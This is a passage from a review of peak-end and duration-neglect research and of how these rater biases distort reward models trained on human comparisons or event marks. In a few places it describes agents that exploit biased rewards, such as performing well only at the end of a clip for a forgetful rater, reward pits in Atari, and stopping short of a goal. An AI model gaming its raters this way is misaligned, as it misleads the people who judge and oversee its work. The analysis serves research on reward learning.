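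Just over half of the students correctly reported that the long trial had lasted longer, but the students' answers about duration had little to do with which trial they chose. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people can know how long an experience lasted without taking its length into account. The experiment is closer to a whole-episode comparison than the film study is, because each person went through two sequences and then picked one.

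### Colonoscopy and lithotripsy

In 1996, Donald Redelmeier, a physician, and Kahneman published a study of 154 patients who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 who had lithotripsy, a treatment to break up hardened masses such as kidney stones. One reason for the study, according to Shadmehr (2013) in *Surprisingly, when we recall a painful experience we seem not*, was that the cold-water students might have preferred the long trial only because their memory of its early part had faded.

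Patients rated their pain every minute during a medical procedure and later judged its total pain. Their judgments followed the worst pain and the pain of the last three minutes. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of 101 colonoscopy patients, whose procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. The length did not significantly affect their judgments. The worst and final moments still predicted patients' judgments a month later. By then, the first and last minutes were about equally long ago, so fading memory alone can't easily explain why the last ones counted more. However, patients may have remembered and repeated their original judgments.

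These patients all had different procedures, and a patient with a mild ending may have had an easier time in other ways. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, removed this problem by randomly assigning 682 patients to the usual procedure or a modified one. In the modified version, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out, which was uncomfortable but not very painful. Patients who had the modified procedure rated their pain in the final minutes at 1.7 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.5 for the usual procedure. Afterwards they rated their total discomfort at 4.4, compared with 4.9. A milder ending therefore improves the memory of an experience, but the effect is small compared with the differences between patients, whose ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.5.

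### A worked example

In its simplest form, the peak-end rule that came out of these experiments averages the most intense moment of an experience and its end. For an experience that is pleasant throughout, with the value $r_t$ in minute $t$ and a length of $T$ minutes, the predicted judgment is

$$
\frac{\max_t r_t + r_T}{2}.
$$

The formula contains no sum over time, so duration neglect follows from it.

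Suppose two agents each play for ten minutes. One steadily gathers useful materials and earns a reward of 2 every minute. The other earns 10 for a spectacular find in minute three, 6 in minute ten, and nothing in the other eight minutes. The table shows how each episode scores under three rules.

| Episode | Total | Average per minute | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20 | 2.0 | 2 |
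| Uneven | 16 | 1.6 | 8 |

The steady agent earned more, but a rater who follows the peak-end rule would rate the uneven one four times as high. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to favour two good minutes over ten useful ones. These reward patterns come from *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (Veselý, Todorov and colleagues, 2026), which found that some learning algorithms can also overrate the uneven pattern.

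A rater who judged by the average would choose correctly here. Averages also ignore duration, but this matters only when episodes differ in length. If one agent earns 20 in five minutes and another earns 20 in ten, their totals are equal but their averages are 4 and 2 per minute.

Raters may also combine the rules. If a rater puts weight $w$ on the peak-end score and $1-w$ on the average, they choose the uneven episode when $8w + 1.6(1-w) > 2$, which is true for any $w$ above one sixteenth. In this example, even a small weight on the peak and end leads to the wrong choice.

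### How much the average explains

The 2003 trial provides some of the best evidence that people use something like an average. Patients' remembered discomfort had a correlation of 0.56 with their average pain, 0.44 with their worst pain, 0.33 with pain in the final three minutes and 0.32 with pain in the first three. Its correlation with the length of the procedure was only 0.10. These results support duration neglect, but average pain was a better single predictor than either the peak or the end.

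The modified procedure also lowered average pain slightly, from 3.7 to 3.5, because it added minutes of mild pain. This could account for part of its effect on memory. Based on the correlation and the spread of the ratings, this 0.2 drop would lower remembered discomfort by about 0.15. That is less than a third of the 0.5 drop the researchers observed, so the ending probably had some effect of its own.

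Other studies also find that more than one measure predicts what people remember. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of people doing a demanding mental task, the average, the peak and the end each helped to predict how much effort and discomfort people remembered, but the total did not. This result fits poorly with the partial-return formula, which adds up the rewards in a clip.

In their meta-analysis *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) found a large peak-end effect that held across all the conditions they examined, so the pattern is not specific to the early experiments. It was stronger than the effects of an experience's duration, its beginning, or whether it was getting better or worse.

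The peak-end effect is weaker in some settings, however. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research in which people from three national samples reconstructed a day episode by episode. Their average feeling, weighted by episode length, best predicted how they judged the day, and they largely ignored how it ended. The paper also notes that the best-known demonstrations involved strong feelings, such as pain, and that evidence from milder everyday experiences is weaker. Watching an agent look for a cave is unlikely to stir strong feelings, so raters may rely more on the average than patients do.

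The same paper cites evidence that the influence of the peak and the end fades somewhere between three and seven weeks after an experience. Raters judge a video within minutes of watching it, so this influence should still be strong.

### Ratings of television pictures

Researchers who study video compression have tested people on a task closer to judging game video, since viewers rate something on a screen rather than their own pain. They rate the quality of a whole clip, in which compression sometimes makes the picture break up or blur for a few seconds.

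Aldridge reports experiments with clips of 10 and 30 seconds. In the 30-second clips, identical faults typically lowered ratings by half a point more on a five-point scale when they came in the last ten seconds than in the first ten. This is a recency effect, meaning that the latest part of a sequence influences judgment more than earlier parts. Aldridge thinks it probably reflects the limits of short-term memory. *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality* (Hands and Avons, 2001) reports both recency and duration neglect in ratings of faults that varied in strength and length.

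Hamberg and de Ridder, in *Time-varying Image Quality*, had viewers rate the quality of a three-minute video continuously as it played. Viewers also gave overall ratings to segments of 10, 30, 60 and 180 seconds from the same material. To predict the overall ratings from the continuous ones, the researchers used a form of averaging in which each moment's weight decays exponentially with its distance from the end. In a video of length $T$, such a weight can be written as

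$$
w(t) = e^{-(T-t)/\tau},
$$

where $\tau$ sets how quickly the influence of earlier moments fades. The second half of the video then has the share $1/(1+e^{-T/(2\tau)})$ of the total weight. The table uses $\tau = 30$ seconds, a value picked only for illustration.

| Length of video | Share of weight on the second half |
|---|---|
| 1.7 seconds | 51% |
| 10 seconds | 54% |
| 30 seconds | 62% |
| 3 minutes | 95% |
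| 5 minutes | 99% |

With this value, a rater of the 1.7-second Atari clips would weigh all the steps almost equally, while a rater of a five-minute episode would almost ignore the first half. A larger $\tau$ would weaken the bias, but it would still grow with video length.

Picture faults are simpler to judge than play, because a blurred picture is equally bad whatever came before it, while the last move in a game may be good or bad only because of an earlier one. Unlike a viewer looking for blur, a rater who has to follow a plan also has a reason to remember how it began.

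### Do people judge from the moments they remember?

One explanation of the peak-end rule is that people judge an experience by sampling a few moments from memory. Extreme and recent moments come to mind most easily, so they have the most influence. Consistent with this explanation, when people had to wait before judging a described holiday or a series of music clips, they remembered the early parts relatively better, and those parts influenced their judgments more.

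Mason, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation*, tested the account more directly. In each of 32 rounds, participants saw seven two-digit amounts of an imaginary currency, one at a time. They then had 15 seconds to type as many as they could remember, and they bid for another amount drawn from the same range. The bid measured how highly they valued the sequence. The memory test came before the bid in half of the rounds and after it in the rest.

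Among the 33 people who completed every round, the average of all seven numbers predicted bids better overall than the average of the numbers each person recalled. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people judge from the moments they remember. The average of all seven also predicted bids better than a running average that gave more weight to recent numbers. The recalled numbers predicted bids better than all seven only when the memory test came before the bid. Mason and colleagues suspect that recalling the numbers had acted like seeing them again.

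The researchers then analysed the judgments with a model that allowed each person to mix strategies. Four people relied mainly on the numbers they recalled, six relied mainly on all the numbers shown, and the other 23 fitted a combination of the two.

The result suggests that people can keep a fairly accurate running impression of a sequence without remembering its parts. But each sequence lasted only about 17 seconds, and the screen showed the value of every item. Someone rating a Minecraft episode has to work out the value of each moment while following several minutes of action, and has many more chances to miss something.

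The best way to help raters depends on the explanation. If the problem is memory, a rater could overcome it by replaying the early part of an episode before answering. Replay would help much less if people give too much weight to peaks and endings even when they have all the information.

### Judging someone else's experience

Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier experiment that points towards the second possibility. In 1992, Carol Varey and Kahneman gave people short series of discomfort ratings, supposedly made every five minutes by someone going through an unpleasant episode such as listening to loud drilling. The episodes lasted 15 to 35 minutes, so each series had only three to seven numbers. People judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it added five more minutes of discomfort.

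The peak and the end together accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in the judgments, and duration accounted for only 3 per cent more. In the two series above, adding the final 4 lowers the peak-end score from 8 to 6 but raises the total from 15 to 19. The plain average also falls, but only from 5 to 4.75. The series were so short that forgetting could hardly have caused the error.

In the colonoscopy study, the doctor and nurse at each procedure also judged the patient's overall discomfort, without seeing the patient's own ratings. Kahneman and colleagues report that the worst and final moments dominated these judgments too, and that the length of the procedure made no difference. A doctor watching a patient is in some ways like a rater watching an agent, since both observe another's behaviour for several minutes and then judge it as a whole.

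A doctor estimates how much someone suffered, whereas a rater decides how well an agent did a task. In many tasks the ending deserves extra weight. In the BASALT cave task, for example, a rater who ignored the final seconds would not know whether the agent had succeeded. Giving the ending extra weight becomes a mistake when it makes the rater overlook something earlier that also mattered, such as damage to a village in the first minute.

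People also seem to care whether the last moment they saw was a real conclusion. In an experiment that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, people talked with a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions. Those who thought the relationship was over judged it largely by how they had felt in the last conversation, but those who expected to meet again did not, so the effect came from the sense of an ending and not just from recent memory. The last few seconds of a clip may therefore sway raters less if the agent runs out of time halfway through building a house than if it finishes.

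The peak is harder to define for game video than for pain. The films in the 1993 study were either pleasant or unpleasant throughout, so the most intense feeling always matched the rest of the film. An agent may make a major discovery and a serious mistake in the same episode, and the rule doesn't specify which is the peak. In a study of simulated queues by Ziv Carmon and Kahneman, people who joined an unusually short queue felt hopeful for quite a while, even when it moved slowly, and then disappointed when they gave up hope of a short wait. Their overall judgments reflected only the disappointment. Raters might similarly forget four minutes of good play if the agent fails at the end.

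Back (2025) reports that the effects of peaks and endings on people's judgments of their own well-being depended on whether the question was general or more specific. Fredrickson and Kahneman suggest that drawing attention to time might overcome duration neglect. The detailed questions in the BASALT competition, such as whether a player had harmed the village, could similarly help raters by prompting them to recall particular events, although the organisers did not test this.

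Asking people to rate an experience as it happens does not correct their overall judgment of it afterwards. The film viewers and the cold-water students gave continuous ratings, and the patients gave one every minute, but they still neglected duration when they judged the whole experience. Their moment-by-moment ratings contain the information they neglected, and a program can add up those ratings without favouring the peak or the end.

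None of these experiments asked people to judge an agent's play, so the size of the effect in that setting is uncertain. Researchers could measure it by adapting the cold-water design, showing raters a recording in which an agent damages a village and a longer version in which the agent then does some minor damage before stopping. The longer version only adds harm, so raters who preferred it would be making the same mistake as the students who chose the longer trial.

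## Reward learning from raters who overweight the end of a video

A reward model that adds up the rewards in a clip will learn inaccurate rewards from a rater who judges mostly by how the clip ends. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark that tests how learning algorithms cope with imperfect raters, using programs that compare clips with various human weaknesses. One of these programs, the myopic rater, gives later steps more weight than earlier ones.

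### A simulated rater with a short memory

The myopic rater gives a clip $A$ of $L$ steps the score

$$
S_{\text{myopic}}(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \gamma^{L-t}\, r_t,
$$

where $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The last step has a weight of 1, and each step before it counts for less by the same factor. This is the reverse of the usual discount in reinforcement learning.

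Suppose a rater compares two five-step clips and $\gamma = 0.9$. One clip earns 3 at the first step and nothing afterwards, and the other earns 2 at the last step. The first step has a weight of $0.9^4$, or 0.656, so the reward of 3 counts as 1.97, while the reward of 2 counts in full. The rater therefore picks the second clip, although its total reward is lower.

The bias grows quickly with length. The table shows the weight of a clip's first step as a share of the last step's weight.

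| Clip length | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 66% | 96% |
| 25 steps | 8% | 79% |
| 50 steps | 0.6% | 61% |
| 300 steps | almost 0 | 5% |

Lee and colleagues did not fit this weighting to human data. They assumed it because people may remember the end of a clip better, and they acknowledge that perhaps none of their simulated raters matches real behaviour exactly. They set $\gamma$ to 0.9, which halves a reward's weight about every 6.6 steps further from the end of the clip. At 20 steps a second, the weight halves every third of a second, which seems much faster than a person's memory of a video would fade.

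The formula also gives no extra weight to the peak. In the earlier example of two ten-minute episodes, a peak-end rater preferred an agent that earned 10 in minute three and 6 in minute ten to one that earned 2 every minute. With $\gamma = 0.9$ per minute, their myopic scores are 10.8 and 13.0, so a myopic rater prefers the steady agent. An algorithm that handles one of these biases may therefore still fail with the other.

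### What B-Pref found

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods, one of which was an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. The agents learned two walking tasks from 50-step clips and two robot-arm tasks from 25-step clips. Both methods modeled raters as adding up the rewards in a clip with equal weight on every step, and neither was given information about which weakness the rater had.

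Both methods did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did poorly when the rater chose partly at random or picked the wrong clip 10 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues chart the myopic rater's results but do not discuss them, so their main warning is about random errors rather than the overweighting of endings.

These tasks were probably a mild test of the bias. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry 65 per cent of the weight, but a walking robot earns some reward at every step, and a robot that walks better in the last ten steps has often walked better throughout the clip.

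Short clips cut at random points can also help an ordinary reward model average out the bias, because the same event comes early in some clips and late in others. In five-step clips with $\gamma = 0.9$, every event gets an average weight of 0.82, so the events' relative values stay roughly right. This doesn't work for whole episodes in which certain events always come early. For example, if agents in a building task do most of their damage while gathering materials in the first minute, a myopic rater will undervalue that damage in every comparison.

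Researchers still use B-Pref to represent imperfect feedback. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, trained simulated robots for users with different tastes and compared perfect labels with "B-Pref noise", using 25-step clips. With 12 simulated users, the noise lowered average satisfaction with their method from 0.51 to 0.39 in one task, while satisfaction rose slightly in the other three. Because the study had a single noisy condition, it doesn't isolate the effect of overweighting the end. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, cited B-Pref when noting that human labels are noisy, and tested their method on 50-step clips with varying amounts of injected noise.

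### Rewards that depend on what came before

An algorithm could also learn how the rater combines the moments of a video. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, let the reward for a step depend on everything that happened before it. Their model carries a hidden state, a short list of numbers that it updates at every step:

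$$
h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad G = \sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}).
$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action, $\delta$ is the learned rule for updating the hidden state $h$, and $G$ is the predicted judgment of the whole trajectory. The hidden state can represent something in the game that the recorded state leaves out, or something in the rater's mind. The model is an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time. Training reduces the squared error between $G$ and the label for the whole trajectory, so the network has to learn both the hidden state and the step rewards without direct labels for either.

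This kind of model can represent a peak-end rater, although Early and colleagues did not test one. The hidden state needs only the highest reward so far, $M_t$, and the latest reward, $r_t$. If every reward is zero or more and both numbers start at 0, the step reward

$$
\tfrac{1}{2}(M_t - M_{t-1}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_t - r_{t-1})
$$

adds up to exactly the average of the peak and the end. In the uneven ten-minute episode, it gives 10 in minute three, −5 in minute four, 3 in minute ten and nothing in the other minutes, for a total of 8. The steady agent gets 2 in the first minute and nothing for the nine useful minutes that follow. A myopic rater is simpler still, because its hidden state is just the score so far.

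In one of the five tasks that Early and colleagues tested, an agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key. The recorded state contains the agent's position but not whether it has the key. A model without memory predicted the total reward with an average squared error of 7.76, while the researchers' preferred LSTM reduced this to 0.39. They then trained agents on the learned rewards and gave them the reward model's hidden state as an extra observation, because an agent in the treasure zone otherwise can't tell whether it will earn reward there. Agents trained with the preferred LSTM performed nearly as well as agents given the true reward and the true hidden information, and outperformed them in two tasks.

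A program supplied all the labels, however, and each label was the exact total reward of a trajectory, which people would find hard to report. The researchers tested the effect of errors by swapping labels between trajectories. In nearly every case, they had to swap at least 30 per cent of the labels before the preferred LSTM performed as badly as the memoryless model trained on perfect labels. But each task used several thousand labelled trajectories, and watching even 3,000 five-minute episodes would take 250 hours.

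### Learned weights for each step

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, learned from comparisons made by people. Their model scores a clip as

$$
S(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} w_t\, \hat r_t,
$$

and the difference between two clips' scores goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on the steps up to $t$, as in the LSTM model. The weight $w_t$ depends on the entire clip, so a later event can change how much an earlier one counts. The weights add up to 1, which makes the score a weighted average.

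The model uses a transformer, a network that learns which parts of a sequence are relevant to one another. One layer summarises the clip up to each step. Another uses both earlier and later steps to produce the weights. If a four-step clip has rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −3, equal weights give a score of 0. If the network puts 0.7 of the weight on the last step and 0.1 on each of the others, the score is −1.8. The network learns the weights by fitting the raters' choices, with no built-in preference for endings or peaks.

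The raters were the researchers themselves, who compared three-second clips of 100 steps and could declare a tie. An algorithm then used the learned rewards to train agents from existing recordings. The table compares the results with those of a plain-sum model and an LSTM adapted from Early and colleagues. Maze and locomotion scores are scaled so that an expert gets 100, and robot-arm scores are success rates in per cent. The scripted rater adds up the true rewards with equal weights.

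| Tasks | Rater | Plain sum | LSTM | Preference Transformer | Agent trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.3 | 58.8 |
| | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 78.6 |

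With human labels, Preference Transformer had the best average of the three models in every group of tasks, but this doesn't show that it succeeded by learning how people weight the moments of a clip. In the maze, its advantage over the plain sum was almost the same when the labels came from the scripted rater, which weights all steps equally. Its use of history probably explains much of that advantage. Kim and colleagues suggest that history helps the model produce a reward that is easier for an agent to learn from.

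On hopping and walking tasks, Preference Transformer beat a model that simply sums rewards by 21 points with human labels and by less than 1 point with scripted labels. This fits the idea that people don't simply add up rewards. But most of the 21-point gap came from one set of Hopper recordings, on which the summing model averaged 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30.3 across eight runs.

The agents also never used the weights. Kim and colleagues trained them on $\hat r_t$ alone and left use of the weights for future work, so the weights could affect the agents only by changing the rewards the network learned.

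In the clips the researchers examined, the weights rose sharply at important events, such as a turn towards the goal or the robot flipping over. This resembles a peak effect more than an end effect. The researchers did not test whether the last moments of a clip got extra weight.

The instructions could also have led raters to give extra weight to the end of a clip. Raters of the two-legged walker were told to mark down a robot that was about to fall, even if it had travelled farther than the other. If a robot is about to fall when its clip stops, the rater has good reason to focus on the last few frames, and a network trained on those answers should learn to give those frames more weight.

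Short clips also limit what the experiment can show about memory. Kim and colleagues report that rating took at most ten minutes for most sets of recordings, including some with 500 comparisons. For those sets, raters spent at most 1.2 seconds on each pair, less than half the length of a clip. If the figure is right, raters often answered before a clip had finished and could hardly have overweighted its ending.

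### Should the model keep the bias?

Labels alone can't show whether a rater has forgotten the beginning of a video or cares more about the end. One rater might value every success equally but have partly forgotten the early ones, while another remembers them all but thinks the early ones matter less. If the second rater discounts early successes by as much as the first has forgotten them, both will make the same choice in every pair, and collecting more labels won't distinguish them.

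Changing where the video stops could help distinguish a memory bias toward the end of the video from a preference for tasks that end well. If a rater gives more weight to the same event whenever a clip stops just after it, memory is a plausible explanation. Whole-episode comparisons can't provide this evidence, because the video and the task end together. Even with clips, the test would need care, since people in the delivery experiment also looked ahead from where the van stopped.

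Early and colleagues ask whether an agent should maximise rewards with the rater's bias or without it. They leave the question open, but argue that the reward model has to include the bias either way. An algorithm can remove the effect of forgetting only if it has an estimate of how much the rater forgot.

If $\gamma$ were known, the algorithm could easily correct for the bias by using the myopic weights to predict the rater's choices, then training the agent on the rewards without those weights. In the five-step example, this would restore a first-step success from 1.97 to its value of 3. But if the rater had remembered everything and really valued that success at 2, the same correction would raise it to 3.05.

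The correction becomes riskier as the video gets longer. For a 300-step clip with $\gamma = 0.99$, it multiplies the estimated value of the first step, and any error in that estimate, by 20. If a rater has almost completely forgotten the beginning, their feedback contains very little information about it for the algorithm to recover.

Preference Transformer learns weights and then drops them, but this may not correct for raters who overweight the end of a video, because different combinations of weights and rewards can produce the same score. In a two-step clip, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 with rewards of 1 and 3 give a score of 2. Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 with rewards of 2 and 2 give the same score, with the same contribution from each step. The rater's comparison therefore fits both sets equally well, yet an agent trained on the first set of rewards would value the second step three times as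 much as the first, while an agent trained on the other set would value the steps equally. Other clips may narrow the choice, but the result still depends partly on how the network happens to divide importance between weights and rewards.

Whether to remove a known bias depends on what the agent is for. Early and colleagues describe a holiday planner that learns from customers' star ratings and prioritizes the key moments of a trip. If the aim is for customers to remember their holidays fondly, it makes sense to keep the peak-end pattern. A game agent is usually meant to do the task well, including the parts the rater forgets. If it is trained to satisfy a forgetful rater, it could learn to perform impressively at the end and poorly at the start.

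### Looping videos side by side

Changing how raters watch the videos could reduce the bias before it reaches the labels. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) showed people two short videos side by side, so neither came first. The videos looped endlessly with no time limit, so raters could check any part again.

Looping also means the last thing a rater sees may not be the end of the video. A rater who answers halfway through the second showing has just rewatched the beginning. Like any replay, this mainly helps against forgetting.

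Bewley and Lecue say only that they aimed to "partially mitigate the peak-end effect". They collected comparisons from 62 people in one experiment, but their results compare learned rewards and trained agents. They report no comparison with videos that played once, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Bewley and Lecue's reward model still gave every step equal credit, which caused a problem that looping can't solve. In FoodLava, a maze task, the agent had to reach food. Most recorded runs that got to the upper third of the maze went on to the food, so the reward model learned to give a large reward for being anywhere in that third. The trained agent crossed most of the maze but had no incentive to go the rest of the way. Bewley and Lecue suspect that equal credit kept the model from attributing good judgments to the final stretch, which deserved extra weight in this task.

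Looping adds little time only when the videos are short. Bewley and Lecue estimate about an hour of human time for just over 600 comparisons, or about six seconds each. Watching a pair of five-minute episodes a second time would add at least five minutes to each comparison, so raters of long recordings need a way to move freely through them and return to particular moments.

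## Marking good and bad moments in five-minute episodes

For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team had raters click on moments of progress or error in five-minute episodes rather than sum up each episode as a whole. The system used these event marks to compare earlier and later moments of the same recording.

The recordings came from the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house with objects that players can move. One player, the setter, gave instructions or asked questions, and the other, the solver, responded. The setter was always a person, while the solver was a person in some recordings and an agent in others. In a third kind of recording, a second person watched the agent, took control when it was failing, finished the task and handed control back. Recordings of two people provided long stretches of good play,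 and those with takeovers showed mistakes followed by corrections.

### Why raters saw one recording at a time

Setters either invented their own tasks or improvised on a prompt such as "Ask the other player to hand you something". The Interactive Agents Team says two recordings were hard to compare because the rooms, tasks and conversations all varied.

The BASALT organisers avoided this problem by giving both agents the same task in the same world. The team considered a similar approach, in which a person would attempt the same interaction twice from the same starting conditions while the agent behaved differently each time. It rejected this partly because starting conditions are hard to control in settings such as robotics. Long interactions can also diverge after identical starts. If one agent asks which ball the setter means and another picks up a ball at once, the two conversations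 may soon have little in common.

Raters instead scanned a single recording by moving the mouse left and right. They saw the room from the solver's viewpoint, with the dialogue alongside. The instructions asked for a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or made progress toward it, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. If the setter had asked the solver to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, raters were to give positive marks for picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf. They were to give negative marks for wandering into another room or knocking things over. Raters also marked what the solver said, so a relevant question about which ball to move counted as progress.

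The team collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, an average of 14 per episode, or one every 21 seconds. At five minutes each, the episodes total about 30,000 hours of video, but raters could skip through them, and the team doesn't report how long the marking took. Episodes had an average of 1.2 raters each, so most had no second set of marks to check the first against.

### Turning marks into comparisons

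The reward model gives each moment $t$ of a recording a utility $U(t)$, a score for how well the episode has gone so far. It calculates this from all the images and dialogue up to that moment. Training compares the utilities of two moments in the same recording, using the Bradley-Terry formula with moments in place of clips. The team calls this the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model.

For an earlier moment $t_1$ and a later moment $t_2$, the penalty depends on the marks between them:

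$$
L =
\begin{cases}
-\ln \sigma\big(U(t_2) - U(t_1)\big) & \text{if all the marks are positive,}\\
-\ln \sigma\big(U(t_1) - U(t_2)\big) & \text{if all the marks are negative,}\\
C\,\big(U(t_2) - U(t_1)\big)^2 & \text{if there are no marks.}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $C$ sets the importance of unmarked stretches. Training skips any pair of moments with both positive and negative marks between them.

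Suppose a rater places positive marks at 20 and 45 seconds and a negative mark at 70 seconds. The table shows how training treats four pairs of moments.

| Pair (seconds) | Marks between them | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 30 | Positive at 20 | Raises the later utility above the earlier one |
| 60 and 80 | Negative at 70 | Lowers the later utility below the earlier one |
| 30 and 80 | Positive at 45, negative at 70 | None, because the marks are mixed |
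| 50 and 60 | None | Holds the two utilities level |

If the model gives utilities of 0.2 at 10 seconds and 0.5 at 30 seconds, the difference is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.55. Widening the difference to 2 would reduce the penalty to 0.13. For the unmarked pair, a difference of 0.3 gives a penalty of $0.09C$, and training pushes the difference towards zero.

A few clicks produce many training pairs. In a 90-second recording with only these three marks, 40 per cent of all possible pairs push utility up, 12 per cent push it down, 25 per cent hold it level and 22 per cent are mixed. The pairs overlap heavily, so they don't contain thousands of separate judgments, but together they locate each change in utility. For example, utility must rise between 19 and 21 seconds but stay level from 21 to 44, so the model can fit both requirements only by placing the rise close to the click.

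Including the unmarked pairs also means treating two minutes without a mark as two minutes without progress or error. This is reasonable if the rater watched the whole recording, but it also teaches the model to ignore anything the rater skipped.

Skipping mixed pairs loses some information about overall progress. The marks in the example show that the agent did something useful at 45 seconds and something harmful at 70, but not whether it was better off at 80 seconds than at 30. The agent might still be better off if it picked up the right object and then knocked over a cup, but perhaps not if it then lost the object. Both sequences produce one positive and one negative mark, so the model can learn the difference only from patterns across many episodes.

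### Reward as a change in utility

A high utility doesn't earn the agent any reward by itself. The reward for a step is the change in utility:

$$
r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t),
$$

where $x_t$ stands for everything observed up to step $t$. When these rewards are added up without discounting, every intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, which leaves

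$$
\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = U(x_T) - U(x_0).
$$

Suppose utility starts at 0, rises to 1 at the first mark and 2 at the second, then falls to 0.5 at the third. The rewards are 1, 1 and −1.5, which sum to 0.5, the final utility minus the starting utility.

With this reward, an agent that picks up the duck and then stands still gets nothing for waiting. If dropping the duck returns the learned utility to its old value, an agent that repeatedly picks it up and drops it gets no net reward, and the design would avoid the reward pits that Ibarz and colleagues found in Atari. But because the model reads the whole history, it could mistakenly raise utility each time the agent picks up the duck.

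### Training the agent

Before any episodes were marked, an agent had learned by imitating people in the Playhouse and was often competent. The team used this agent's network as the starting point for both the reward model and the improved agent. It also created extra examples of failure by replacing the instruction in some recordings with one from another recording, so the solver's behaviour no longer matched the instruction.

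For reinforcement learning, the system recreated the room from a recorded episode and replayed the setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely. The agent could practise without a person present, but the replayed setter could not answer its questions or react to what it did. The agent continued to learn by imitation throughout this training.

People then gave the trained agent instructions in live five-minute sessions and judged whether it succeeded. It succeeded 89 per cent of the time, significantly more often than the agent trained by imitation alone, and it also finished tasks faster. The paper gives this rate as 93 per cent of the human level in one place and 92 per cent in another, which implies that human solvers succeeded about 96 or 97 per cent of the time.

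On a scripted task where the agent had to put one object next to another, reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate of the imitation agent, which had stopped improving with further imitation training. The resulting agent did better than the original on all six scripted tasks, and also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

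Another comparison supports using human marks. The team trained agents on programmed rewards for the six scripted tasks. These agents did well on those tasks but struggled with people's own instructions. Raters scored them poorly on 162 situations taken from sessions in which people had tried to challenge the agent, where the agent trained on human marks did significantly better than one trained only by imitation.

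The team also repeated the cycle of recording, marking and training on one task, building a tower. It recorded 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, trained a better agent, and recorded another 66,000 episodes with that one. The agent from the second round scored higher than people on the task. The team notes that raters have to keep judging new behaviour as the agent changes, as raters of short clips did in 2017.

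These results show that event marks can improve an already competent agent, given a very large amount of data. The team did not train an agent on clip comparisons for the same tasks, so we can't conclude from these results that marks work better than clip comparisons.

### Predicting the marks directly

The team built a simpler reward model to predict where raters would click. It estimated the probability of a positive mark, a negative mark or no mark at each step, and the team used its predictions as rewards of 1, −1 or 0. Reinforcement learning with this model performed better than imitation alone but significantly worse than training with the inter-temporal model.

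One reason may be that marks are rare. With 14 marks in 4,500 steps, a model that always predicted "no mark" would be right 99.7 per cent of the time. Exact prediction also depends on details that hardly matter to the task, such as whether a rater clicks when the agent touches an object or half a second later.

Comparing moments makes such differences less important. If the rater in the earlier example had clicked at 21 seconds instead of 20, the labels could have changed only for pairs with a moment in that one second, or about 2 per cent of the pairs in the 90-second recording. The researchers did not test whether this explains the gap between the two models.

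### Short-sighted agents

The team's main objection to its method is that it may not capture preferences about long stretches of behaviour well. Raters may concentrate on local progress and mistakes because these are easier to judge, and the method gives every mark equal weight. A rater who gives one mark for entering the right room and one for completing the task cannot show that the second matters more.

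An agent trained on such marks might avoid a step that raters usually dislike, even when the task requires it. Suppose the setter wants a toy from the bottom of a pile. Raters usually give a negative mark for knocking objects aside, but here the agent has to do it to reach the toy. A careful rater would recognise this as progress, while one who marks each action by how it looks would teach the agent to leave the pile alone.

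Discounting can make the problem worse, because intermediate utilities cancel exactly only without a discount. The team trained its agent with a discount factor of 0.96 per step, so a reward 17 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. If moving the pile lowers utility by 1 and reaching the toy 17 steps later raises it by 1.5, the undiscounted total is 0.5. With discounting, the total is $-1 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = -0.25$, so the agent would do better to stay where it is.

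The team says the obvious remedy is to collect judgments of longer interactions, but these would provide less frequent feedback. Event marks leave less room for peak-end effects than such judgments do, because a rater can mark an early mistake without having to remember it at the end. Those effects might still influence which moments seem worth marking, since a dramatic mistake is easier to notice than a slow, wasteful detour.

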